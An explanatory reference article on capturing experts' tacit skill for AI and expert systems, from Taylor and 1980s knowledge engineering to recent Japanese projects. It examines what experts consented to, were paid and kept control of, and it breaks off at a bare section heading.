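# Consent, pay and ownership when experts' tacit skill is captured for AI

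## What is tacit skill, and what does it mean to capture it?

Tacit skill is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Capturing it means turning it into a record, or into a component of an AI system, that others can use without that person. Employers have tried to do this for decades, often when experienced staff were about to retire, and for most of that time they produced documents for colleagues to read. An AI system can now use such a record to do part of the work itself, long after the expert has left. It therefore matters what the expert agreed to, who earns from the result and who controls it.

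Experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, watch for necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys bowel tissue, mostly in premature babies. According to Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, they know that any of several small changes in a baby may be the beginning of the disease. But most babies on the unit will probably show those changes at some point anyway, so the nurses follow them over time and worry when they see a cluster rather than a single sign. Miletello found that the teaching literature at the time did little to help new nurses learn this.

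Nurses elsewhere in the hospital give similar accounts. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review, gathered eleven papers in which senior nurses described sensing that a patient was getting worse, sometimes while the vital signs were still normal. Novices relied on the measurements. In *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*, an interview study, one nurse could say only that such patients "look different" and that the difference was hard to explain. These are self-reports, and people tend to remember the hunches that came true. They are decent evidence that experienced nurses act on something they cannot fully describe, but much weaker evidence that they are right to act on it.

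### Knowing how and telling how

The standard account of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with a cyclist, who knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or quite a wrong idea, of how he does it. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist attends to the ride (focal knowing) and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them (subsidiary knowing), so he cannot report them. Concentrating harder does not help, because attending to the adjustments spoils the ride, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

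Polanyi thought judgement worked the same way. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from textbooks but learn to recognise the disease at the bedside. Most people can pick out a friend at a glance, though their description of that friend would fit millions of strangers. He accepted that outside study could recover some of the missing detail, as when motion studies break a movement into its parts and identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the parts must still find the knack of combining them. He also noticed that a clue looks different once somebody isolates it, which is a problem for anyone who plans to interview experts about the clues they use.

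The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player memorises and can recite them all, but may still play badly. Even if he would play well by considering the right maxim at the right moment, choosing that maxim and seeing how it fits the position are themselves things he can do well or badly. If doing them well took a further maxim, he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. At some point he has to know how to apply a maxim, and no additional fact can replace that ability.

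Ryle attacked intellectualism, the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* treats his opposition as the received view, though the argument continues. Capturing skill does not depend on settling that argument, and it matters more that Polanyi and Ryle described different obstacles. Polanyi's cyclist cannot put the skill into words, while Ryle's poor chess player has all the words but cannot use them. Ryle was even willing to grant that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person succeeds. A handbook that an expert writes before retiring faces both obstacles, because the expert leaves things out and the reader cannot apply everything that remains.

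Economists tend to distinguish tacit from codifiable knowledge by how easily it can be passed on. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, defines codifiable knowledge as explicit rules and procedures that manuals, books and databases can easily pass on (in this reference, "codified knowledge" means codifiable knowledge that someone has written down). Tacit knowledge is the intuitive remainder, and the two complement each other. In investment banking, filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, but choosing the model and spotting anomalies that the standard checks would miss take tacit knowledge. In Ide's account, tacit knowledge is held by individuals, so passing it on requires the expert's direct involvement, and the expert's time limits how much can be passed on.

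The expert systems of the 1980s needed somebody to state the rules, whereas a machine-learning program can work out how to do a task from inputs paired with good answers. One example is tuna grading, which Red Dot's *TUNA SCOPE*, a design-award entry, describes as a tacit skill that takes years to acquire and that far fewer masters now practise. The Star's *Sushi meets AI* (2020) recounts how Kazuhiro Shimura of the Japanese advertising company Dentsu set out to build an AI grader that works from pictures of the tuna's cut tail. Dentsu trained the software on thousands of these pictures. In the company's own test, it gave the same grade as human experts more than four times in five, according to Inter Press Service's *A sushi restaurant chain in Japan is using AI to evaluate tuna*.

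Nobody had to explain what good tuna looks like. Tacit skill can't be captured by description, but it can be captured from enough recorded examples, even if its owner still can't explain it. Those examples may capture only part of the skill. Agreement with graders is a looser test than being right about the fish, and the disagreements, fewer than one in five, could easily include the difficult cases for which a merchant most wants an expert. A photograph of a tail also records only the visible signs of quality.

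A machine can also reach the kind of judgement an expert makes without capturing any expert's skill. *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial with 3,003 very low birth weight infants in nine neonatal units. Fewer babies died in the group whose staff could see a score that a monitor computed from the baby's heart rate. The score gives an early warning, which is roughly what an expert nurse supplies, but it was derived from heartbeats and not from nurses' decisions. A nurse whose annotated cases had trained the monitor could ask for a say in its use or a share of the income, but it is hard to see what claim a nurse would have on this one, however closely its warnings matched hers.

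### Four ways to capture a skill

An organisation can capture tacit skill by questioning experts, watching them work, collecting the traces their work leaves, or paying for examples and grades. Real projects mix these methods, which differ in what they capture and in how much they need the expert to cooperate.

Asking experts to explain their work is the oldest way to capture tacit skill. When a chemical specialist at the manufacturer LyondellBasell was about to retire, the consultant Pam Holloway held structured interviews of two to three hours each over one week, according to SHRM, the American human-resources association. She asked about the difficult parts of the job rather than procedures that anyone could have written down. Deloitte, the consultancy, describes a European energy utility that worked with its veteran gas engineers to turn their diagnostic methods into step-by-step guidance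 for call-centre staff. An agent two weeks into the job used the guidance on a suspected leak and told the caller to leave the house, which exploded shortly afterwards. The example comes from client work by eGain, which sells knowledge-management software, so it was selected as a success story. The method is also limited to what experts can put into words.

Watching experts work reveals some of what they could not say. Holloway filmed the parts of the sessions that seemed to need pictures, and a successor who shadows an expert also watches. An observer can see the expert's hands and the order and timing of the work, but not what the expert noticed and dismissed, which is most of the neonatal nurse's skill.

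Traces are by-products of ordinary work, such as emails, repair tickets, corrected drafts and chat messages. Deloitte recommends collecting knowledge from the collaboration tools where staff already solve problems, partly because asking people to set aside time each day for documentation rarely works. A guide from the University of Vermont suggests analysing communication patterns to find the person everyone emails when the server crashes, years before that person resigns or retires. This analysis shows whose knowledge to capture but not what they know, though the messages themselves may contain some of it. Unlike an interview, trace collection doesn't need the expert's help and may happen without the expert noticing.

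Paying for examples or grades is the method closest to how AI developers work. A specialist writes model answers, marks a machine's attempts or corrects its mistakes, and the results become training or test material. This largely avoids Polanyi's obstacle, because the specialist only has to exercise the skill, not explain it. The transaction is also visible because somebody commissions the work and sets a price, which doesn't happen when skill is captured from old emails. The developer may then keep the material as text to give a model or use it to adjust the model's internal numbers, and this choice affects what anyone can later trace or take back.

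### Consent, compensation and ownership

Consent concerns who may record a skill and who may reuse the recording. Compensation concerns who receives money, or something else of value, in return. Ownership concerns who controls the result and so can copy, sell, alter or switch it off. The three are easy to confuse because a single contract can deal with all of them in one paragraph.

In practice, an expert can do well on one of consent, pay and ownership and badly on another. Suppose a hospital pays a senior nurse generously to annotate two hundred cases for a training course. Three years later it licenses the cases to a company building a triage model, under a clause that gave the hospital all rights in the material. She has no complaint about the fee, but she expected the cases to be used to teach students, and she cannot refuse the new use. A retiring engineer who let a successor film everything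 for free, on the written condition that the film never leave the workshop, would earn less than the nurse but keep far more control.

Public argument often concerns only one of consent, pay and ownership. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Shawn Fain, president of the American car workers' union UAW, argued at a UAW conference in June 2026 that workers should share in the money carmakers gain from automation. A carmaker could meet this demand for pay in full without letting any worker refuse to be recorded.

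A deal to transfer a skill is hard to write down when part of the skill is tacit. In Ide's model, outsiders can see how productive an expert is but not the insights behind the results, so no contract can fully specify or verify what one person passes to another. Ide uses this to explain why novices exchange their labour for training and cannot simply borrow the money to pay for it. An expert who sells skill to an AI developer plausibly faces the same difficulty. Neither side can list what is being sold, so it is hard to set a price or limit how the skill is used. The expert also has to agree before there is a system to test, whereas the developer can at least test it once it is finished.

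### What retirement changes

The number of people in this position is less certain than published figures suggest. Deloitte writes that more than 30 million Americans will turn 65 in the next four years, at a cost of US$6.9 trillion to US$9.6 trillion in lost output, citing a 2024 study for the Alliance for Lifetime Income, an annuity-industry group. As worded, the head count cannot be right. US births never rose much above 4.3 million a year during the baby boom, so four years of 65th birthdays should come to well under 20 million. The 30 million probably covers a longer period that began when the study came out, and it counts people turning 65 rather than people retiring.

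The dollar range deserves at least as much caution, since Deloitte sells advice on preserving knowledge and does not show how much of the loss comes from missing skill rather than missing workers. Sharma (2026), who runs the industrial AI vendor IFS Nexus Black, has a similar commercial interest and estimates that retirement will open at least 3.8 million jobs. Deloitte also cites official Bureau of Labor Statistics data, which it reads as showing that average job tenure in the United States fell from 4.6 to 3.9 years over a decade. That would leave successors less time to learn what a veteran knows.

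Surveys show that employers worry about losing retirees' knowledge but mostly do little about it. APQC (2025), a benchmarking organisation, found that concern about departing retirees was widespread, especially among senior leaders and board members, but that few organisations were fully prepared. According to a blog post from ATD, the trade association for workplace trainers, 7 percent of industrial companies consistently capture retirees' knowledge, about 74 percent rely on colleagues passing it on in person, and 9 percent use AI to mine stored conversations. Deloitte's figure, that 92 percent of organisations fail to capture such knowledge consistently, comes from an eGain press release. The pattern is believable, but the precise percentages come largely from sources that sell solutions to the problem.

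Deloitte lists fear for job security among the reasons staff resist sharing what they know. That fear has less force for an expert who retires in six months than for a colleague of forty, because the retiring expert has little future pay to protect. But an expert who hands everything over in the last month may be giving up paid consulting work after retirement. Over three years, Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from suppliers, to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were working badly. The former employees still had skill to sell because Ford had not captured it before they left. The total in Stan (2026), *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, also includes promotions, so the evidence is not specific to retirees.

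Some experts will want to hand over their skill. Deloitte advises employers to tell staff that documenting their expertise establishes their legacy, with their name on the record, frees them from repetitive questions and wins recognition from leaders. It doesn't include money among these benefits, although it mentions unspecified incentives at one car manufacturer. This is advice on how to persuade staff, and evidence of what retirees feel is scarce. In The Express Tribune's *Sushi meets AI*, the tuna buyer Shingo Ishii admitted to mixed feelings about the AI grader, which he expected to become a common tool within 10 to 20 years, but he had not yet retired. If the wish to leave something behind is as common as Deloitte supposes, many experts will share their skill sincerely, but those who badly want the record to exist will also accept weak terms.

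Once the expert leaves, nobody may be left who can tell when others are misusing the record. A neonatal nurse still on the ward would notice if a checklist built from her cases led staff to chase single signs, but after retiring she wouldn't hear about it. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, described a similar problem across the company. Experienced people left before their knowledge reached the systems meant to replace them, and in Stan's account the automated tools then amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws. The veterans Ford brought in now run mandatory weekly design reviews and correct the tools. Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of initial quality. The company credits a change of culture, and the ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the veterans. It also helped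 that Ford could find experienced engineers and put them back to work, and that recalls costing billions of dollars a year showed something was wrong.

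## How was skill captured before machine learning, and what did the experts get?

Ford had to bring engineers back because it had let them leave with what they knew. Employers were trying to avoid that long before computers could use a record of someone's skill. The American engineer Frederick Taylor described the best-known early method in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). He told managers to find ten or fifteen workers who were especially good at a job, break their work into elementary movements and time each one with a stopwatch. Managers were then to discard the slow and useless movements and combine the quickest into a standard method for everyone.

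Taylor's workers earned more for following the method they were given, whether or not anyone had learned anything from them. By his own account, which historians have questioned, the pay of labourers loading pig iron at Bethlehem Steel rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day while each man's daily load nearly quadrupled. Taylor also thought that a worker who suggested a better method should get full credit and a cash premium, but he proposed neither for a worker whose method a manager had worked out by watching.

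Unlike a stopwatch, the record-playback machine tools that General Electric and a few other firms developed in the late 1940s stored the movement itself. A machinist cut the first part by hand while the machine recorded its own motions on tape, and playing the tape back produced copies. Manufacturers mostly chose numerical control instead, in which a programmer prepares the machine's instructions from a drawing. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that they did so largely because record-playback left the machinist in control of the program. Another explanation is that numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to machine by hand, and the US Air Force was paying for it. Both explanations could be true.

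A tape held the movements for only one part, so a firm that wanted a different part had to go back to the machinist, which gave the machinist bargaining power. Knowledge engineering, the 1980s practice of interviewing experts and writing their knowledge as rules for a computer, was meant to remove that limit, because rules could apply to cases the expert had never seen.

### How knowledge engineers built a system

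The engineers first had to choose an expert, and they often chose one who was about to retire. Peter Friedland worked at IntelliCorp, which sold this technology. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, he recalled that many of the most successful systems began with a client "scared to death about someone retiring". The manufacturer 3M, for example, had one man who knew everything about adhesives, down to what a hospital emergency room should use to glue a wound. These are the memories of people who built and sold the systems, so they are better evidence of why clients came than of how well the systems worked.

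Interviews came next. When engineers asked experts for general principles, they tended to get textbook answers, so they also gave the experts real cases and asked them to think aloud. As an expert worked through a case, the engineer could note what information she asked for and in what order, what she ignored, and when she made up her mind. This recovered some of the kind of knowledge that Polanyi's cyclist could not have reported, but only the part that showed up in the expert's words or requests.

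The engineer then turned the notes into rules of the form "if this is true, then that follows". A typical system held hundreds or thousands of these rules, according to the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, a set of wall texts and background papers from a 1985–86 exhibition. Here is a small example from an imaginary baker who can tell why an industrial oven is malfunctioning. The numbers, from 0 to 1, show how confident she is in each conclusion.

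- Rule 1: IF the loaves on the left are paler than the rest, AND the burner flame is steady, THEN hot air is reaching the loaves unevenly (0.8).
- Rule 2: IF hot air is reaching the loaves unevenly, AND the fan is running at normal speed, THEN the left duct is blocked (0.9).
- Rule 3: IF nobody has cleaned the ducts for six months, THEN the left duct is blocked (0.5).

A program can run these rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the observations and draws whatever conclusions follow. In backward chaining, it starts from a possible conclusion, such as that the left duct is blocked, and looks for rules that would establish it. Rule 2 would, but it depends on whether the air is uneven. Rule 1 can determine that from the colour of the loaves. No rule can determine the colour, so the program prompts the user to look.

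The numbers are combined using a scheme that Stanford researchers devised in the 1970s for MYCIN, a program that advised on infections. A conclusion's certainty is the rule's number multiplied by the certainty of its weakest condition. If the user is sure of the observations, Rule 1 gives 0.8 for uneven air, and Rule 2 gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a blocked duct. Rule 3 adds separate support of 0.5. Two supporting values *a* and *b* combine as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so the result is 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.86. This figure is less precise than it looks, because the inputs are the baker's guesses about her own confidence and nobody has counted blocked ducts.

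Testing came last, and afterwards the engineer usually had to go back to the expert. Suppose the program is given an old case and identifies the duct as the cause. The baker disagrees, because the trays on that side had come from the cold end of the room where the dough rises. She would have touched a tray before considering the duct, but she never mentioned this because she doesn't think of it as diagnosing an oven. The engineer improves Rule 1 by adding the condition that the dough must have gone in equally warm on both sides, but would have missed this if none of the test cases had happened to include a cold tray.

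The finished rules were partly the engineer's work. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977), by a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field, opens with PUFF, a program for interpreting lung function tests. PUFF's rules were not in any medical textbook. Engineers "extracted and polished" them while working intensively with a specialist in lung physiology, whose knowledge Feigenbaum called partly public and partly private. An expert who claimed to own such rules would have to account for the engineers' contribution and for the knowledge that other specialists already shared.

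### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems called the slow work of getting rules out of experts the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to America about expert systems. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), from a later session of the same pioneers' meeting, he said the man answered, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

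Computers were expensive too, but their price was falling. In a July 1986 article among the Computer History Museum exhibition papers, Dwight Davis reported that the top machines built specially for AI programs cost $100,000 to $200,000, while Xerox was already selling a smaller one for under $10,000. Experts' time did not get cheaper in the same way, and the person whose knowledge was worth capturing was usually the one the company could least spare for months of interviews.

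Rules also became harder to manage as they accumulated, since a new rule could change the conclusions of existing ones. A system with 150 rules has 11,175 possible pairs, and although most pairs don't interact, somebody has to know which ones do. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the high expectations of the time with some actual projects, and warned that rules often left out the limits of the knowledge behind them. The baker's first rule had this fault, because it worked for warm dough but didn't include that condition.

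Paul Harmon, who followed the industry as an analyst, pointed out at the Computer History Museum meeting that human experts keep learning from books and conferences, while a set of rules stays the same. He thought that even a first-rate set would be out of date within a year or two unless people maintained it. This is a problem when a company builds the system because an expert is retiring, since she is the person best placed to correct it. A retired expert might have charged a high fee for that work.

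The bottleneck probably doesn't explain the whole decline of the industry. Three people, all with a stake in the answer, offered other explanations. Doug Lenat, another pioneer at the meeting, blamed tools so complicated that customers switched off their best features. Brad Allen of the software company Inference thought that early government money had misled the firms about their market. He also thought that customers who had tried the technology found it too expensive or decided to do the work themselves. Friedland put more weight on management and on the ordinary short life of start-ups.

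Some systems did save companies money. The computer maker DEC told Davis that XCON, which worked out which components a customer's order needed, saved it $18–20 million a year in manufacturing costs. Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S* reported that Sekisui Heim, a Japanese maker of modular houses, invested about $3.5 million in expert systems and estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Both figures for savings are the companies' own. They show that captured knowledge could be worth a lot to an employer, but not how much of the saving came from any one expert.

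### Campbell's Soup and Aldo Cimino

The most quoted case of a retiring expert from this period is Aldo Cimino of the Campbell Soup Company. In *Canning Knowledge*, Jo Ann Oravec, who studies information systems, describes a system developed for the company in 1985 and names Cimino, who was retiring after 44 years, as one of the experts assigned to it. Two of Oravec's claims about the system need checking: that it gauged how long to cook the company's products, and that the company reportedly wanted to replace Cimino with it instead of training skilled apprentices.

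On the first claim, the evidence favours a different account. The Computer History Museum wall text, written within about a year of the system, calls it the Cooker Advisor. Campbell's built it with help from the electronics company Texas Instruments to diagnose faults in the cookers that sterilised its canned food. The text also gives one of the system's rules in English: if the temperature is off at a particular cooling spray, the air signals into and out of the temperature controller are correct, and the valve it operates is not open, then the valve isn't working properly, and the user should check the instruments and the air signal.

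This rule is about a stuck valve and doesn't set a cooking time. The program could have had a timing function elsewhere, but the rule is much better evidence of what it did than a later one-line description. The confusion is understandable because a sterilising cooker has to hold food at the right temperature for long enough, and a fault can spoil the process. The program used backward chaining, as the baker's rules do when they start from a blocked duct. It was a troubleshooting guide for equipment, built from the knowledge of people who had been repairing it for years.

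The second claim is harder to settle, and the evidence supports only part of it. Cimino was already leaving, so he did not lose his job to the system, but Campbell's plausibly wanted a system it could consult after he left. Friedland remembered the Campbell's project as the "same thing" as 3M's, where the company was afraid of losing a retiring expert. But he thought one of two other companies had built the Campbell's system, and a colleague from one of them corrected him on the spot, so his memory deserves limited weight.

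Sellers of expert systems encouraged hopes of needing fewer people. *Machinery of the Mind*, a book about AI research in the 1980s, describes a brochure at a Texas conference that promised the systems would reduce "staffing requirements". The museum's exhibition included a similar example from NASA, a program that let one operator run a space-shuttle navigation console that had previously needed three. But the exhibition also presented a wind-shear program for airports as a backup that would not replace the human controller. Purposes varied from system to system, so a general enthusiasm for cutting staff doesn't show what Campbell's intended.

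Evidence about the apprentices is missing. To show that the company chose the system instead of training people, we would need to know whether it had been training successors to Cimino and whether it then stopped. Oravec qualifies the claim with "reportedly". The Cooker Advisor still needed somebody at the plant who could find a valve and read an air signal. A junior technician might have learned something from being led through the diagnosis, or might have learned only to type in readings. Neither account shows which. The wider effect on training is covered later in this reference.

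Even less is documented about consent and pay. Neither Oravec's description nor the museum's text mentions what Cimino agreed to, whether he could have refused, or whether he received anything beyond his wages. The museum's text credits Campbell's and Texas Instruments but does not name him. His name did survive, unlike those of most experts in these stories. The two descriptions are poor evidence that he got nothing extra, since texts this short could easily omit a bonus or a company dinner.

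### Preserving expertise and selling it

Feigenbaum, the writer Pamela McCorduck and the computer scientist H. Penny Nii collected success stories of this kind in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), which has a chapter on preserving and selling expertise. Preserving a worker's expertise lets an employer keep doing work it already did, while selling it gives the employer a new product.

Nippon Steel wanted to preserve its operators' skill. *Expert System for Blast Furnace Operation at Kimitsu Works* (Amano, Takarabe and colleagues, 1990) describes a system that went into practical use on two of the company's furnaces. Its rules represented what the most experienced operators knew, combined with sensor readings. The steelworks itself used this knowledge, and any gain would have come as steadier furnace operation, so an operator would have struggled to say what his share was worth.

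Schlumberger, the oilfield services company, built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of how rock layers tilt around a borehole, which help geologists judge where oil might be. Lenat, who had worked on the system, told the Computer History Museum meeting that one of the main reasons for building it was that the company's best expert, Al Gilbreath, was about to retire. The company feared that none of the available junior staff would do nearly as well, and capturing even a fraction of the difference would have been worth the cost.

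For a time Schlumberger charged separately for the system, at 50 cents a foot, so a 4,000-foot borehole brought in $2,000. Captured skill rarely had such a visible price, and the company could easily have paid the expert a few cents of each foot's charge. Nobody at the meeting mentioned such an arrangement. Reid Smith, who had worked on the system with Gilbreath, could not say how much it had earned in total.

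Smith's other recollections complicate any claim Gilbreath might have made. He recalled that the biggest improvement in the system's performance came from better software for picking out features in the raw signal, which the rules relied on. He also thought that the graphics, which he had written himself, had more impact than anything else. Smith is not a neutral judge of his own graphics, but his point about the signal is believable, because a rule about a pattern in the rock is useless if the program can't find the pattern. A fair share for the expert would have been well below the full 50 cents, and it would have shrunk as engineers improved the rest of the system.

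Gilbreath's knowledge was also local. He knew the Gulf Coast of the United States best, and what he knew applied to similar geology, such as the Niger Delta, but not to western Canada, where the oil lies in ancient reefs. Gilbreath could presumably have told a colleague that, but a customer buying an interpretation by the foot depended on Schlumberger to know where the rules stopped working.

### What did the engineers leave out?

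Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, spent several years from 1986 observing AI laboratories. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she argued that knowledge engineers had too simple an idea of knowledge, treating it as something that sat in one expert's head, that the expert could state, and that was either right or wrong. They relied on interviews and seldom watched experts do their ordinary work. As a result, they mistook people's descriptions of their work for the work itself and left out the social part, such as knowing whom to phone, whose report to distrust and what colleagues would sort out between them.

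Jo Ann Oravec (2014) makes a related complaint in *Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)*. She criticises the period's interest in "canned experts" and its focus on the know-how of individuals, and prefers collaborative approaches. If she and Forsythe are right, the problem affects consent and pay as well as accuracy. A company that interviews its star technician also captures things she picked up from the people around her, but it leaves them out when it asks for permission or decides on a bonus.

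The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought better interviewing would not solve the problem. In a television discussion broadcast in early 1986, which *Computer Chronicles Revisited 55* recounts, he argued that people use rules when they are learning a skill. With experience they stop using rules, recognise situations similar to ones they have met, and do what worked then. An engineer who asks for rules therefore gets a beginner's version of the skill. Dreyfus estimated, without offering measurements, that expert systems could do about 80 or 90 percent as well as the experts. He wanted to call them "competent systems", though he said competence was valuable. He also accepted that computers could beat people at some calculating tasks.

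The engineers had a reasonable answer to Dreyfus. Gary Hendrix, the founder of the software company Symantec, agreed on the same programme that there was some truth in what Dreyfus said, but he distinguished academic work on the limits of machines from turning existing techniques into useful products. A product can help with the cases its users meet without containing everything an expert knows, and testing it against real cases will expose many of the things that interviews missed. The engineers also knew that experts know more than the textbooks contain, which was why they interviewed them.

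That defence works well for the Cooker Advisor. A technician can check whether a valve is open or shut, and an answer that is usually right saves a phone call. It works less well for the neonatal nurse in the previous section, because no single sign is enough to tell whether a baby is ill. Forsythe's criticism matters most after the expert leaves, because colleagues could ask about whatever the rules had missed while the expert still worked nearby.

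### What the experts received

None of these accounts mentions a royalty, bonus or fee for any expert. The most likely explanation is that most of the experts were employees who gave interviews during working hours, so their wages covered the work and nobody thought a separate payment was due. This is an inference from the lack of any mention of payment. The sources are mainly recollections and publicity from people who built, sold or bought the systems, and they had little reason to record what experts were paid. A later section covers whether the law would require an employer to pay more today.

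Credit was more varied. The 1981 conference paper that introduced the Dipmeter Advisor lists Gilbreath among its authors, and Robert Fallat, the lung specialist behind PUFF, co-authored the paper describing that program. Both men worked closely with researchers, who usually acknowledge help through authorship. Other experts tended to be credited collectively or not at all. Amano and colleagues attribute their rules to "the most experienced operators". Friedland said that a system for scheduling space-shuttle repairs, which saved more money than any other system he and his colleagues built at NASA, contained the expertise of "two experts", but he did not name them.

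The experts had a strong bargaining position, at least briefly. An employer afraid of losing an expert should be willing to pay, and an expert a few months from retirement can refuse with little risk to her career. Her position weakened with each rule she handed over, until the main thing she had left to sell was keeping the rules up to date. If Harmon was right that rules became outdated within a year or two, a paid agreement to revise them would have been worth asking for, but no such agreement appears in these cases.

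No expert appears to have kept a say in where the rules went next, either. Peter Hart had worked at Syntelligence, a company that built expert systems for financial risk. The historian Hansen Hsu asked him what had become of the knowledge in those systems after the company was sold. Hsu told the Computer History Museum meeting that, according to Hart, it had stayed inside the buyer's business and more or less disappeared, and other people were now having to work much of it out again.

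## How is expert skill captured now, and where does it end up?

Skill that a company captures today is less likely to be lost than the knowledge in Syntelligence's systems, because it is usually stored as recordings, transcripts and text files that staff can copy into the next system. The company can also train a model on these files, and afterwards nobody can identify what any one expert contributed to the model.

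### Exit interviews

TechnipFMC, which supplies equipment to the oil and gas industry, has a seven-step programme for retiring experts. According to APQC, the company first identifies an expert and commits resources, and then its staff:

1. write a plan for the project;
2. interview the expert and the wider group involved in the transfer;
3. narrow the results to knowledge that is both critical and unique;
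4. map that knowledge, noting its context, owner and purpose;
5. plan how to fill the gaps, beginning with the largest ones in the most critical areas;
6. produce the material and promote it to the people who should use it;
7. close the project and celebrate.

A knowledge engineer in the 1980s tried to collect enough rules to run a whole program, whereas TechnipFMC focuses on the knowledge it would otherwise lose. The list from step 3 is close to an inventory of what the expert could sell, although the company draws it up. APQC describes the handover as an emotional time for experts who are thinking about their legacy, and the celebration as a way to honour them and win support for the programme. In its account of the programme, APQC does not mention payment or a right to decline.

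Few employers are this organised. In a survey of 1,000 organisations that APQC ran with the software vendor eGain, 8 percent said they consistently capture knowledge from retirees, 22 percent said they do so most of the time, and 16 percent don't try. The 92 percent that Deloitte quotes is very probably all the organisations outside that 8 percent.

Some companies now use an AI system to interview experts. Kawasaki Heavy Industries built one with the IT company NTT Data for engineers who design blowers and similar machines. Judging vibration in these machines depends on reasoning that veteran engineers had never fully written down. The system draws on the company's design documents to question the experts, then stores their answers. A separate tutoring program uses the stored answers to respond to younger engineers' questions and gives the basis for each response.

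Kawasaki's account appears in NEDO's *成果発表カタログ* (2026), a catalogue of entries to a contest run by NEDO, a Japanese government agency for industrial technology. One theme of the contest was turning manufacturers' tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. NEDO does not vouch for the entries. Kawasaki reports that the interviews produced knowledge that no existing document contained. It expects each design evaluation to take the expert half an hour instead of eight hours, and the younger engineer twelve hours instead of sixteen. If that is right, most of the time saved is the expert's, and a retired engineer could otherwise have sold those seven and a half hours back to the company as a consultant.

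### Recording manual skill

Interviews work badly for skill that is mostly manual, so other entrants filmed people working. Service engineers at Daikin, an air-conditioner maker, wear a camera around the neck during maintenance. The company has collected more than 3,000 hours of video this way and used it to train a system that checks whether an engineer has missed a step when inspecting a control board. The engineer presses a button at the end of the job and gets a text message with the result.

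The system's detection accuracy was 91 percent at a training centre but 76 percent at real sites, where the lighting and other conditions varied. Daikin wants to reach 90 percent on site and add more uses. Once it does, it expects the veterans who support field staff from the back office to get 40 percent fewer queries.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries filmed welders doing TIG welding, which it uses for products from power plants to rockets. The welder works with a tungsten electrode under a shield of inert gas, and the quality varies a lot with the welder. The company's *MHI and Algomatic Win Second Place in the NEDO GENIAC-PRIZE Program* (2026) describes how staff upload videos of experts and novices, and an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) picks out the differences. The comparison helps identify which of the hundreds of visible details matter, a problem that a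 film of the expert alone would leave unsolved.

Not every difference between an expert and a novice is a skill, though. An expert may hold the welding torch at an odd angle because of a bad shoulder. At Mitsubishi, experienced welders check whether the system's output makes sense, and the company lists plausible but false statements among the problems it still has to fix. It forecasts that the system will shorten training by about 30 percent.

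Two craft firms have put their skill into trained models. Momentum Factory Orii colours copperware in Takaoka, where the craft is 400 years old and people learn it mostly by watching and listening. The firm trained a language model on work records, technical theory and interviews with its craftspeople, and the model writes instructions meant to put the knack of colouring into words. Noritake, a tableware maker founded in 1904, trained an image generator on several thousand designs from its archive so that sales staff can show customers ideas in the company's style. Generations of designers built that style, and many had presumably left before anyone could have asked them about AI.

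There is little evidence of what the workers in these projects were told. A guide that NEDO based on the winning entries warns that staff may not cooperate, but it treats this as a workload problem. It advises collecting data in ways that add no extra work, as Mitsubishi did by asking only for video and Daikin did by choosing a camera that engineers don't have to hold. The guide doesn't discuss permission or payment. Making the camera less noticeable gives engineers less to complain about, but it also gives them fewer occasions to ask what the footage is for.

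NEDO's list of winners, *「GENIAC-PRIZE」 受賞者一覧*, shows prizes of ¥50 million for Daikin and its partner Fairy Devices, and ¥40 million for Mitsubishi and its partner Algomatic. The named winners are companies, and the list doesn't show whether any of the money reached the people in the videos.

The confectioner Juchheim has a plan to pay people who invent recipes. It makes Baumkuchen, a German cake that bakers build up in thin layers on a rotating spit, adjusting the time for temperature and humidity. *Japanese AI-trained robots used to replicate confectioners’ abilities amid labour shortage* (Akaike, 2026) reports that the company's robot, Theo, learned from its skilled workers through cameras and image sensors, and that about 20 businesses now have one on loan. Juchheim's president, Hideo Kawamoto, says in *AI Preserves Japan’s Cake Craft* (de Bomford, 2025) that the company can track each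 recipe and pay its inventor royalties under what it calls a "recipe copyright".

As with Schlumberger's charge by the foot, a royalty would be easy to calculate. But de Bomford's article gives no sums and names no baker who has received a royalty. According to the article, the funds can go to city projects and confectioners' associations. Juchheim promises royalties for inventing a recipe, so a baker who taught Theo when to lift the cake from the heat, using someone else's recipe, might get nothing.

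### COLLEAGUE.SKILL

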